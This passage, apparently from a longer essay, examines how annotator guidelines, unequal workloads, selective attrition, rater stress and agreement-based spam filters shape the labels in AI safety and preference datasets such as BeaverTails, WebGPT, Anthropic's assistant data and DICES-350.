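The annotators may also have learned which answers the researchers would accept. AIJet collected their questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily in April and May. An annotator who saw nothing wrong with a chatbot supporting legalization could learn that labels reflecting this view were rejected, and change her labels while keeping her opinion. The gradual climb over two months fits this explanation better than it fits a single change of instructions. Ji and colleagues write that the yes-or-no questions helped annotators in "understanding our intentions",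 which is compatible with both explanations.

If annotators learned from written instructions, a new team could reproduce the labels from the document. If they learned from rejections, part of the standard exists only in the researchers' reactions. The project could have separated the explanations with a few records:

| Record | Clearer instructions | Selection of people | Learning what is accepted |
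|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over time among annotators who stayed throughout | Jumps when the instructions change | Stays flat | Climbs gradually |
| Agreement of unscreened newcomers who get the final guidelines but no feedback | About 90% | Low | Low at first |
| Annotators' private opinions compared with their labels | May differ | Mostly match | May differ |

The first row requires only annotator identifiers, dates and a list of arrivals and departures, which a labeling company would normally have. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes another useful record, in which annotators note the guideline behind each label. BeaverTails does this in part by including a harm category with each unsafe label. But a category such as "controversial topics" covers many rules, and safe labels have no category.

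Without such records, researchers can try to infer each annotator's rules from her labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fit simple models that predict an annotator's labels from what a text mentions, such as ammunition. They want to distinguish people who misunderstood the task, people who read an ambiguous rule differently, and people with different values, because each problem needs a different remedy. They concede that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, since clarifying a rule requires a moral choice. The BeaverTails researchers made such a choice when they resolved the dispute over gun control by writing more detailed criteria that favored one side.

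### A written standard or a record of opinion

Whether this matters depends on what the labels are for. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways of annotating. In prescriptive annotation, researchers write one standard and annotators apply it, even if they disagree with it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views. A social media company enforcing its content policy should use prescriptive annotation, and a researcher studying what people find hateful should use descriptive annotation.

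In prescriptive annotation, high agreement is a success. Disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, and the researchers should fix the problem. In descriptive annotation, high agreement on a contested subject is a warning that some of the views the project was meant to record may have been lost or silenced. Röttger and colleagues argue that most dataset creators have not chosen between the two approaches, so their datasets serve neither purpose well.

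They also rank 11 datasets on abusive language from most descriptive to most prescriptive, based mainly on the instructions, the number of annotators per item and the treatment of disagreements. By these criteria, the BeaverTails safety labels are strongly prescriptive. The guidelines run to several pages with worked examples, only about three annotators labeled each pair, and the researchers made the final decisions.

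The BeaverTails guidelines told annotators to mark strong subjective opinions on politics as unsafe and a neutral account of both sides as safe. The same category includes eating dog meat and comments on pop stars. The guidelines list encouraging users to join demonstrations under violence and abetting crime. Many people would reject that last rule, but annotators who did still had to apply it. A year earlier, Anthropic had taken nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), largely letting crowd workers decide what counted as harmful.

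Ji and colleagues nevertheless present BeaverTails as human preference data. They write that their annotators strive to judge by "universal values", and acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds could narrow the range of preferences in the data. That is a serious limitation if the dataset is meant to survey opinion, and so is the 90% rule, which they don't list among the limitations. The annotators' backgrounds matter much less if their job was to apply a written policy, because the labels would then depend mainly on who wrote it.

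BeaverTails annotators agreed with each other on safety labels 81.7% of the time, close to the rate expected if they met the 90% standard. By the same calculation as for InstructGPT's cutoff, two people who each match the researchers 90% of the time should agree with each other 82% of the time. Given that 55% of the labels are "unsafe", the observed agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63.

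The annotators agreed much less on the rankings, 62.4% of the time for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness. If each comparison is a choice between two answers, kappa is about 0.25 and 0.22. Two people who each match a fixed set of answers 90% of the time must agree with each other at least 80% of the time, so the annotators cannot all have matched one fixed ranking at that rate. The researchers may have applied the 90% rule only to the safety labels, or they may have approved rankings that they would not have chosen themselves. The figures in *Safe RLHF* suggest the latter, since annotators there agreed with each other on only 67–69% of the separate rankings while researchers approved at least 90%.

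BeaverTails is thus less uniform than its acceptance rule implies. The safety labels follow one standard fairly closely, while the rankings still contain a lot of disagreement. Some of that disagreement is surely noise, because two answers to the same question are often about equally good or bad.

### How developers use the labels now

The group's later datasets rely more on AI. For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), 28 annotators saw a recommended label and an analysis from OpenAI's GPT-4 before deciding. The researchers explain that human labels had remained inconsistent even after extensive training. They required 80% agreement in a first check by GPT-4 and 85% in later checks by people. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators did (83.8%). That is a good result for applying a policy, but labels from annotators who have seen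 GPT-4's answer are weaker evidence of what people think. The guidelines also classed comparisons that depend only on personal preference as unmarkable.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes BeaverTails-V, a successor to BeaverTails that includes images. Annotators looked at different aspects of an image and reached different conclusions. The team treated these differences as a problem to reduce and introduced graded levels of harm to make the labels more consistent.

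Developers still use all three datasets, often without discussing whose judgments they contain. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses BeaverTails-V for training and testing. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) treats the original labels as correct when scoring a safety classifier. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) trains models on BeaverTails and scores them with reward models from the same project, so a model can do well by learning the Peking team's standard, though the paper also uses GPT-5.1 as a separate judge. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) keeps only PKU-SafeRLHF items on which the goals of safety and preference coincide, and calls them "absolutely safe".

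Researchers who do characterize the labels describe them differently. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) describes a subset of PKU-SafeRLHF as designed for "value alignment". *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) comes closer to treating the labels as a policy, since it includes BeaverTails among the datasets for a reward model that adapts to different safety policies. Oesterling and colleagues also study safety policies, but describe BeaverTails as lacking detailed guidelines. Ji and colleagues printed their guidelines in an appendix, so the labels evidently circulate without them.

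It is easy to mistake a difference of policy for a labeling error. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents debate whether answers violated written policies from outside the project, such as OpenAI's usage rules. Depending on the setup, the verdicts matched 89–92% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels in a sample of 180, but only 59–75% of the BeaverTails labels in another sample of 180. Suleymanov and colleagues present their system as a way to find label noise in existing benchmarks. Some of the mismatches are probably noise, but a strong political opinion that is unsafe under the Peking guidelines may be acceptable under another policy.

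*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also calls BeaverTails pairs "noisier", because models trained on them picked the safer answer in about 63% of held-out pairs, compared with about 89% on a cleaned dataset. Cleaning a dataset can remove mistakes, ambiguous cases and sincere disagreements, and accuracy rises whichever of these is removed.

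## WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant data: workers who leave or do less

Annotators who quit early or take on little work have less influence over a dataset, even if they never fail a test. Developers fit a reward model to the labels, so someone who supplies 1,000 comparisons counts ten times as much as someone who supplies 100. OpenAI and Anthropic each published enough about the workforce on an early project to show how unequal workloads can be.

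### Five contractors and half the data

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions with references. The paper *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI found 10 contractors through Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. Five of these 56 people provided about half of the data, an average of about 10% each, compared with about 1% for each of the others. If the 21,500 comparisons were spread like the data as a whole, each of the top five made about 2,150 of them on average. At around ten minutes per comparison, that is roughly 360 hours of work each.

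Statisticians describe this kind of imbalance with an effective number of people:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares).

The effective number of contractors would be 56 if all 56 had done equal amounts of work, but it is at most 18 because five people produced half the data. Suppose that 30% of a large pool of workers hold a minority view, and that opinion is unrelated to workload. There is then a 17% chance that none of the five busiest workers holds that view, and a 16% chance that three or more do. Unequal workloads alone therefore make the balance of opinion in the data erratic, but they bias it in a predictable direction only if people with one view tend to work more.

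OpenAI gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons assigned to every annotator. They agreed with annotators 74% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues describe monitoring these rates but don't mention a cutoff. Minority opinions probably mattered little here, because 98% of the comparisons used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

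Workloads have also varied widely in later annotation projects. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a collection of labeled Icelandic blog comments, 170 annotators made an average of 114 annotations each, but the median was 27.5. Participation also fell for later tasks. Researchers can limit the imbalance by asking everyone for the same amount of work. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a large study of people's preferences among chatbots, asked each participant for six conversations, two of each of three types. Some people did more or fewer, so the researchers also released a balanced subset, which keeps 83% of the participants.

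### How Anthropic chose its regular workers

Anthropic chose not to use agreement filtering for its 2022 assistant. It invited US workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to talk with its models and choose the better of two replies at each turn. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They put those who did well on a list of "select" workers and banned a few people for very poor work.

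By starting with the most prolific workers, Anthropic passed over everyone who had tried a few tasks and lost interest. This method doesn't penalize anyone for an unpopular choice between two replies, but someone who found the task distasteful could miss out on regular work even though neither she nor Anthropic had made a decision about her opinions.

Anthropic ended up with around 30 select workers, about half from MTurk and half from Upwork, and regularly sent them its high-priority tasks. The MTurk workers usually produced 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons, so on average each did four to six times as many as an Upwork worker. They opted in to more work and were paid per task, which rewarded quick conversations, while Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour. Hourly pay doesn't guarantee equal workloads, since OpenAI also paid its WebGPT contractors by the hour and their workloads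 were still unequal.

The select workers differed somewhat from the general workers, a larger group on MTurk who worked for Anthropic less regularly and mostly tried to provoke harmful replies. In an anonymous survey, 18 of 115 general workers were 55 or older, but none of the 28 select workers were. About 35% of the general workers had no college degree, compared with 18% of the select workers. Some of this may reflect differences between MTurk and Upwork. The survey did not cover politics, religion or moral views.

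The researchers later checked about 320 comparisons and agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. They called this poor compared with similar projects but suspected that the sample was unusually hard. The largest reward model, trained on the crowd workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from individual inconsistency, which a model averages out, rather than from a difference in values between the two groups.

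Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's conversations. It found that the replies were harder to choose between in more sophisticated conversations, so workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A cutoff on those scores would have removed some of the people whose conversations Anthropic valued most, a problem that applies to agreement filtering generally.

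The workers could also choose what to label. Anthropic warned those who were trying to provoke harmful replies that they might see upsetting content, and frequently invited them to switch to ordinary helpfulness tasks. This was considerate, but it meant that the judgments about harm came disproportionately from people who could tolerate the material, since the most sensitive workers could stop labeling it without leaving the project.

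### A year of unequal departures

Small differences in how fast people leave add up. Suppose a project starts with the two camps from the earlier example, 70% in the majority and 30% in the minority. Each month, 10% of the remaining minority annotators quit, but only 5% of the majority do. After t months, the ratio of minority to majority annotators is

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.95)^t.

After a year, 28% of the minority and 54% of the majority remain. The minority's share of the workforce has dropped from 30% to about 18%, although the developer has removed no one. Two randomly chosen annotators now agree on a contested item 70% of the time, up from 58%. A reward model trained on labels collected after this point scores the majority's preferred reply 1.5 higher than the other, up from 0.85.

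The data for the whole year is less lopsided, because people who quit in June leave behind their labels from January to May. A filter that deletes a rejected annotator's past work would remove those earlier labels. If everyone does the same amount of work each month until they quit, the minority supplies 25% of the year's labels. But if a developer trains mainly on recent labels, the minority's share is closer to the 18%.

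Hiring replacements from the original pool slows the decline in the minority's share but doesn't prevent it. If the project replaces all annotators as soon as they leave, the minority's share is 22% after a year and eventually settles just below 18%, because new minority annotators also leave at the faster rate. The minority's share of new labels is even smaller if its annotators do less work. If the project replaces no one and each remaining minority annotator does half as much work as a majority annotator, the minority supplies only 10% of new labels after a year.

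The majority's 5% a month is realistic for a crowdsourcing platform. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, surveyed MTurk workers for 28 months and estimated that half of them leave the platform within 12 to 18 months, which implies that 4–6% leave each month. A well-run survey panel loses people much more slowly. LISS, a Dutch household panel, loses about 10% of its members a year and recruits new ones from population registers every two years, according to *Births are difficult to predict* (2026). If the minority and majority in the example left at 10% and 5% a year instead of a month, the minority would still make up 29% of the workforce after the first year.

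### Whether people with unpopular views leave sooner

The example assumes that the minority leaves faster. The best evidence that opinion and dropout can be linked comes from short online experiments. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran standard psychology tasks with online participants and saw 30% to 50% of them quit before the end. Collins describes one of their studies in *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*. In it, 198 people stated their position on gun control, half of them explained it in writing, and everyone then stated their position again. Nobody quit the group that didn't have to write, but 36% of the writing group quit, and most of those who quit opposed gun control. The answers of those who finished made it look as if explaining their views had turned people against gun rights.

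A developer who saw only the completed answers would have drawn the same false conclusion. But the experiment doesn't show that people leave because others disagree with them. Participants left when they had to write an explanation, and opponents of gun control may have been less willing to write one for reasons unrelated to the subject. Annotation jobs, including Anthropic's, can also involve a lot of writing. Zhou and Fishbach halved the dropout rate by telling participants why finishing mattered and having them write out a promise to answer open-ended questions.

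In more recent experiments on AI and persuasion, dropout differed between versions in some studies but not all. In the second study of *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested whether talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories, 5.1% of the people assigned to the standard dialogue dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those assigned a single message. In the first study, dropout did not differ significantly between versions. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), 85% of participants in the two versions that briefed them on strategy finished, compared with 92% in the others.

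Dropout did not differ significantly between versions in two other experiments. It ranged from 6% to 8% in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, lost 29% of its participants and attributes this mostly to technical trouble. All four comparisons are between versions of a task, so they can show that one version drives away more people than another. But two versions that lose equal numbers could still both lose mainly people with one opinion.

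Recruitment platforms can make it hard to check who left. In the misinformation experiment, 86 of the 91 people who dropped out did so by returning the task on Prolific, which hides the demographics of anyone who does that. The researchers therefore couldn't compare the people who left with those who stayed, though they calculated that dropout alone could not have reversed their main results.

Difallah and colleagues found that most of the characteristics they recorded, which included age, gender and income, had little effect on how readily MTurk workers took their survey. The main exception was that workers in India took it more often.

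### Why annotators leave

Few of the reasons crowd workers have given for avoiding or abandoning tasks directly concern disagreement. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, collected 148 usable responses from MTurk workers in the United States. Pay was the most important factor in how workers judged an employer, and the median worker wanted at least 12 dollars an hour to accept a task. Low pay changes the balance of opinion among the workers who remain only if people with different views also differ in what they can earn elsewhere.

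Distress is more likely to be connected to opinions. Of the respondents, 23.7% said offensive content can make them decide not to complete a task, and 19.1% said the same of questions about mental health. Huang and colleagues also cite research suggesting that offensive content harms workers more when it is aimed at people like them. If members of an insulted group stop labeling the insults, the remaining annotators may rate those insults as milder, even though nobody quit over a disagreement.

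A significant minority of WebGPT contractors told OpenAI that the task was repetitive, although the vast majority enjoyed it and were glad to have done it. But as with InstructGPT, the survey may have missed the least satisfied people, because OpenAI sent it only to contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks. Boredom is not known to be more common among people with particular opinions.

Dismissal is a form of filtering, but it can be hard to tell apart from attrition. A vendor may stop sending tasks to a worker without formally dismissing her, or she may quit because she expects to be dismissed. If the records contain only the date of her last label, both cases look the same as a formal dismissal.

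Rejected work could connect disagreement to attrition. On MTurk, a rejected task costs the worker her pay and lowers the approval rate she needs to get other jobs. Huang and colleagues found that 36.2% of workers consider how often an employer approves work before they start a task. Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) report in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* that some employers reject whole batches when they don't get the results they expect. This lowers the approval rates of good and bad workers alike and hurts the employer's reputation on workers' forums.

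If a project rejects labels for disagreeing with a reference answer, careful dissenters will have more work rejected than careful members of the majority. This gives the dissenters a financial reason to leave before anyone dismisses them, so agreement filtering would cause selective attrition in addition to removing people directly. This is a reasonable inference from what the workers said, but Huang and colleagues did not test it. Their survey also missed workers who had already quit MTurk, because its respondents were still active there.

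Anthropic required MTurk workers on its 2022 assistant to hold the platform's "Masters" qualification, which may also have excluded workers at the hiring stage. Of the respondents, 55.9% considered the qualification an unreasonable requirement, and one said that Amazon had not granted it to anyone since 2019. If that worker was right, the requirement excluded everyone who had joined the platform in the previous few years, whatever their ability or opinions.

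Knowing why an annotator left helps researchers decide what to fix, such as pay or the choice of material. But to tell whether her departure biased the data, they need to know how her labels would have differed from those of the people who stayed. An annotator who quits over pay may be one of the few who held a particular opinion, and someone who quits in anger over the guidelines may have labeled almost everything as her colleagues did.

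### What a direct measurement would need

No published preference dataset appears to record when each annotator left and why, so selective attrition is a plausible inference that nobody has measured. With only anonymous annotator identifiers and dates, researchers could run a basic test by comparing the first month's labels of people who later quit with those of people who stayed, looking separately at contested items. Researchers can make this kind of comparison in long-running surveys such as the Panel Study of Income Dynamics because the earlier answers of people who drop out are kept.

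The closest existing resource is *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM in which Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original 1,500 participants about 22 months after the first study. The returning group was broadly similar to the original in gender, ethnicity and education, but return rates differed clearly by age. Of the participants who had been 18 to 24 in the first study, 27% returned, compared with 49% of those who had been 55 to 64.

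At a steady rate, these figures mean monthly losses of 5.8% for the younger group and 3.2% for the older one. The younger group's rate is 1.8 times the older group's, close to the twofold difference between camps in the example above. Differences of that size between groups of annotators are therefore realistic, although these groups differ in age rather than opinion, and the missing participants didn't quit a job. Some may have left Prolific or never seen the invitation.

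Of those who returned, 92% said their earlier description of how an AI should behave still represented their preferences. This suggests such views are fairly stable, at least among people willing to take part twice. Kirk and colleagues linked the new data to the original PRISM profiles, so researchers could now check whether participants who gave unusual ratings in the first study were less likely to return.

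### Stress as a rival explanation

Labels can also drift because the annotators themselves change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or distressing material may alter what annotators prefer, which they call rater state shift. They suggest that people under strain may favor replies that immediately validate a user's feelings and put off giving advice. If a share p₀ of annotators would normally prefer such a reply, a fraction f of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises their preference for it by δ, the average becomes

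p₀ + fδ.

In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the preference for the reply by 15 percentage points. The average preference rises from 50% to 53%, which gives the reply a lead of 0.12 in the reward model. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help, because the errors all favor the same reply.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and present the idea as a hypothesis. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot replies. They propose a pilot study of finished models, which could detect the predicted emotional style but not establish that stressed annotators caused it.

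Attrition and rater state shift can produce the same trend in a dataset. In the monthly example, support for the majority's preferred reply rises from 70% to 82% in a year without anyone changing their mind. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving the same items to the same annotators at intervals. If the annotators who stay all year keep giving the same answers while the overall average moves, the cause is a change in who is labeling. Attrition cannot be the whole explanation if their answers change. The items must stay the same because the models that write the replies also change. Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly in the final phase of its project, and its pool of workers changed during the project.

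Even if the same people's answers changed over time, that wouldn't prove stress was the cause. They might have learned which labels the researchers accept, as the BeaverTails annotators may have done. Stress should affect answers more after a run of disturbing material and less after a break, while a learned rule should affect them just as much after a break. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes annotator identifiers, but usually lack records of workload, breaks and what annotators had seen before. For now, only developers and their vendors are likely to have the records this test requires.

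## DICES-350 and a survey of crowd workers: spam filters that remove dissenters

Researchers usually delete the answers of annotators they reject, so nobody can check whether those people were careless or just had unusual opinions. In *Balancing Quality and Variation* (November 2025), Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues tested three common filters on two datasets that still contained the rejected answers. Their study is the most direct published test of agreement filtering. The filters missed most of the spam annotators and often removed sincere people who disagreed with the majority.

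### Two datasets that kept their spammers

DICES-350 contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and had each of them rate every conversation, whereas most projects collect three to five labels per item. For each conversation, raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" made the rater's overall label "unsafe". If there was no "yes", any "unsure" made the label "unsure", and otherwise it was "safe".

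After the raters finished, the researchers flagged 19 for low-quality work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They left these 19 out of their own analysis but kept the ratings in the published data. Raters could also stop at any time during the job, which took about 12 hours at a median of two minutes per conversation, but Aroyo and colleagues don't mention whether anyone did. They collected demographic details only at the end, so they would have none for anyone who quit early.

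The other dataset is the survey in which Huang and colleagues asked MTurk workers about pay and working conditions. Fleisig and colleagues used all 207 workers' answers to 16 opinion questions and counted 40 of the workers as spammers. Two of the survey's researchers had identified spam by reading the written answers, looking for incoherent replies, text copied from the question, and identical answers in several surveys. (They dropped 59 responses in total, so the other 19 were presumably incomplete.)

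Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only these two. Many of the others had no record of who was a spammer, and in several cases the rejected answers no longer existed. Two of the unusable datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, contain preference data.

### How the filters score a person

Each filter gives every annotator a reliability score based only on the labels. The researchers then remove as many of the lowest-scoring annotators as they choose.

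The simplest filter uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It computes kappa between an annotator and each of the others, then takes the average. In DICES-350, it averages 122 values for each annotator.

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a statistical model of how people produce labels. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed it for tasks with right answers, such as deciding which of two events in a text happened first. The model has one true label for each item. On any item, an annotator gives the true label with probability θ, which is her competence. Otherwise she is spamming, and picks a label according to a fixed habit, ξ, that has nothing to do with the item. Her chance of giving the true label is therefore

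θ + (1 − θ) × ξ(true label).

An annotator with a competence of 0.8 who guesses evenly between two labels the other 20% of the time is right 90% of the time. Competence is near zero for an annotator who always clicks "safe", and all of that annotator's guesses are "safe".

The software is given neither the true labels nor anyone's competence, so it alternates between estimating the two. It estimates each item's true label by giving more weight to people with higher competence scores, then uses those labels to update the scores, and repeats. Because the model allows only one true label per item, a person whose answers often differ from that label gets a low competence score, even if she has thought carefully about every answer.

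Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, present a set of measures intended to preserve disagreement. A worker's quality score is the product of two numbers:

worker quality = worker-worker agreement × worker-unit agreement.

Worker-worker agreement is the average similarity between a worker's labels and those of every other worker. Worker-unit agreement compares the worker's label on each item, or unit, with everyone else's labels combined. Both use cosine similarity, which treats each set of labels as a vector of counts and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

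Suppose ten other people label a conversation, and seven call it safe and three unsafe. Before any weighting, the scores for that conversation are:

| Her label | Worker-worker agreement | Worker-unit agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.70 | 7/√(7² + 3²) = 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Unsafe | 0.30 | 3/√(7² + 3²) = 0.39 | 0.12 |

If every conversation split people this way, someone who always sided with the minority would score less than a fifth as high as someone who always sided with the majority, even though three in ten of her peers would agree with her each time.

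CrowdTruth softens this by giving contested items less weight. Among the ten people in the example, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, so the conversation counts about half as much as one with full agreement. The software also gives less weight to low-scoring workers and unclear answer options, and recalculates all the scores until they stabilize. Dumitrache and colleagues wanted to avoid blaming workers for ambiguous material. But a dissenter still loses points on every contested item, and her low score then reduces her influence on everyone else's scores.

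### Removing nobody is hard to beat

Fleisig and colleagues first measured each filter's accuracy, the share of people it handled correctly by removing spammers and keeping genuine annotators. A filter that removed nobody would already be 85% accurate on DICES-350 (104 of 123 people) and 81% accurate on the MTurk survey (167 of 207).

Each removal adds one correct decision if the person is a spammer and subtracts one if she isn't. A filter is therefore more accurate than keeping everyone only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers. Removing 19 people at random from DICES-350 would remove about three spammers and lower the accuracy to 74%.

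In DICES-350, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. Their accuracy peaked at 2–4%, or about three to five people. Even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 spammers would remain. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. In the MTurk survey, no filter beat removing nobody at any setting.

These baselines are a useful check on more favorable results. As Fleisig and colleagues mention, Soberón and colleagues reported in 2013 that CrowdTruth's measures identified spammers with an accuracy of 0.88. In a dataset with 12% spammers, a researcher could get the same accuracy by classifying no one as a spammer.

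Accuracy gives equal weight to removing a sincere annotator and missing a spammer, but a developer might reasonably weight these errors differently. If spammers do much more damage, removing some sincere annotators along with them could make sense, depending on how the removals affect the labels.

### What the filters did to the labels

Fleisig and colleagues tracked disagreement using entropy, which measures how evenly labels are spread over the options. If a share p of the labels goes to each option, then

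entropy = −Σ p log₂ p.

An item that splits people 50–50 has an entropy of 1. A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.88, a 95–5 split has 0.29, and a unanimous item has 0. The strict filter in the two-camps example turned a 70–30 pool into a 95–5 one, so it removed about two thirds of the entropy on contested items.

In both datasets, average entropy per item generally fell as the filters removed more people, and it fell fastest with CrowdTruth. Removing people at random did not have this effect, so having fewer annotators can't explain the drop.

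Removing people who click at random should reduce entropy, so lower entropy is not always a bad sign. But removing people who always click the popular answer should increase it. Suppose 70% of the 104 genuine annotators in DICES-350 call a conversation safe, and all 19 spammers click "safe" every time. The unfiltered data would then have 75% for "safe" and an entropy of 0.82. A perfect filter would restore these to 70% and 0.88. Repetitive spam can therefore exaggerate consensus much as losing dissenters does, which is a good reason to want an accurate filter.

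A more direct test compares the average label on each item after filtering with the average among the genuine annotators alone. In the MTurk survey, the gap barely changed while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, then grew. In DICES-350, CrowdTruth widened the gap fastest. Part of the growth is unavoidable, since averages over fewer people are noisier. Results were less clear for the full distribution of labels, where the gap eventually grew in the MTurk survey but went up and down in DICES-350. The researchers conclude that anyone using these filters should remove fewer than 5% of annotators.

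Researchers can't use agreement alone to decide when to stop removing annotators. Hovy and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that removing the annotator who agrees least always improves overall agreement, with "no natural stopping point" until one annotator is left. They designed MACE to give unreliable annotators less weight without discarding them, so using it as a filter goes against its original purpose.

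### Spammers who give the popular answer

Researchers can also calculate the entropy of one person's labels across all items to see how much their answers vary. Genuine annotators in DICES-350 gave about 60% "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure" labels overall. A person whose labels were split this way would have an entropy of about 1.2, while someone who gave every conversation the same label would have an entropy of 0.

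Most of the spammers had entropy and reliability scores well within the range of genuine annotators. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, had unusually low entropy because they kept giving the same answer. Agreement filters work best against people who answer at random.

Annotators can agree with others often by repeating the most popular answer, like the person in the earlier example who marks everything "safe". On conversations that divide genuine annotators 70 to 30 in favor of "safe", she agrees with a randomly chosen one 70% of the time. Someone who sincerely finds every conversation unsafe agrees only 30% of the time, so a filter based on raw agreement would remove the dissenter first.

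Fleisig and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated spammers, who either answered at random or always gave the most common answer in the dataset:

| Simulated spammers | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | All three filters beat removing nobody | All three filters beat removing nobody |
| Always the most common answer | MACE identifies them perfectly; kappa and CrowdTruth never beat removing nobody | No filter beats removing nobody |

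The filters work against random spam, the kind they were built to catch. Accuracy peaked when the number of people removed equaled the number of spammers.

MACE's results for repeated answers are opposite in the two datasets because the questions differ. In DICES-350, the most popular label varies between conversations. Someone who always clicks "safe" is counted as wrong whenever MACE estimates that the true label is "unsafe", and a fixed habit explains her answers better than competence does. In the MTurk survey, most questions had the same most common rating. A spammer who always gave that rating matched MACE's estimate of the truth nearly every time, so the spammer looked highly competent, and more competent than sincere workers with other opinions.

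Kappa's failure is harder to explain. Fleisig and colleagues attribute it to the high agreement that comes from giving a popular answer, but an annotator who always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero with anyone whose answers vary. That should put her near the bottom of the ranking, although an annotator who usually disagrees with her peers can have a negative kappa and rank even lower. One possible cause is how the software handles two annotators who always give the same answer as each other and never vary it, because the formula for kappa then divides zero by zero. Filtering by kappa did work better than removing nobody with the real DICES-350 spammers, so it is too early to reject it for repetitive spam.

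### From safety labels to preference comparisons

The DICES-350 spammers have low entropy partly because Aroyo and colleagues flagged some people for giving every conversation the same label. The MTurk survey avoids this circularity because the researchers identified spammers from their written answers, while the filters used only the ratings. But most of the spammers' ratings didn't stand out at all, and 16 answers per person give a filter little data. Some of those workers may also have written nonsense in the text boxes but rated the questions honestly. If so, keeping their ratings would be correct, and the filters would be better than their accuracy suggests.

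Neither dataset contains comparisons between two replies. This probably matters because the most common label in a safety task tends to stay the same from item to item, so an annotator can guess it without reading. In a comparison task, developers can shuffle the order of the replies. An annotator who always clicks the first reply then agrees with her peers only about half the time, as she would if she clicked at random, and an agreement filter can detect her. The reversal in DICES-350 is therefore more worrying for safety labels than for preferences. It could still appear in comparisons if annotators used a shortcut that usually matched the majority, such as always choosing the longer reply.

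Agreement filtering can remove sincere dissenters in both kinds of task, because spam and sincere disagreement can both lower an agreement score. *NUTMEG* addresses this by extending MACE to allow separate answers for each group. In simulations, its competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

But researchers must first know which group each annotator belongs to, and crowd workers may not tell them. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% said that questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and 41.5% said the same about gender. Researchers could instead infer the groups from people's labels. Either way, *NUTMEG* treats disagreement within a group as error, so it is likely to discount the labels of a person whose views are unusual for her group.

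Fleisig and colleagues measured the damage through the overall distribution of labels, which doesn't show whether some groups lost more of their sincere annotators than others. The public DICES-350 data links each rater's labels to age, gender and ethnicity, so a researcher could rerun the three filters and count the sincere annotators removed from each group.

### Timing and questions with known answers

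Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the labels, such as how long people take, their record on earlier jobs, and whether they can answer questions with clear, known answers. This is sensible, because a dissenter who reads carefully can pass all of these tests.

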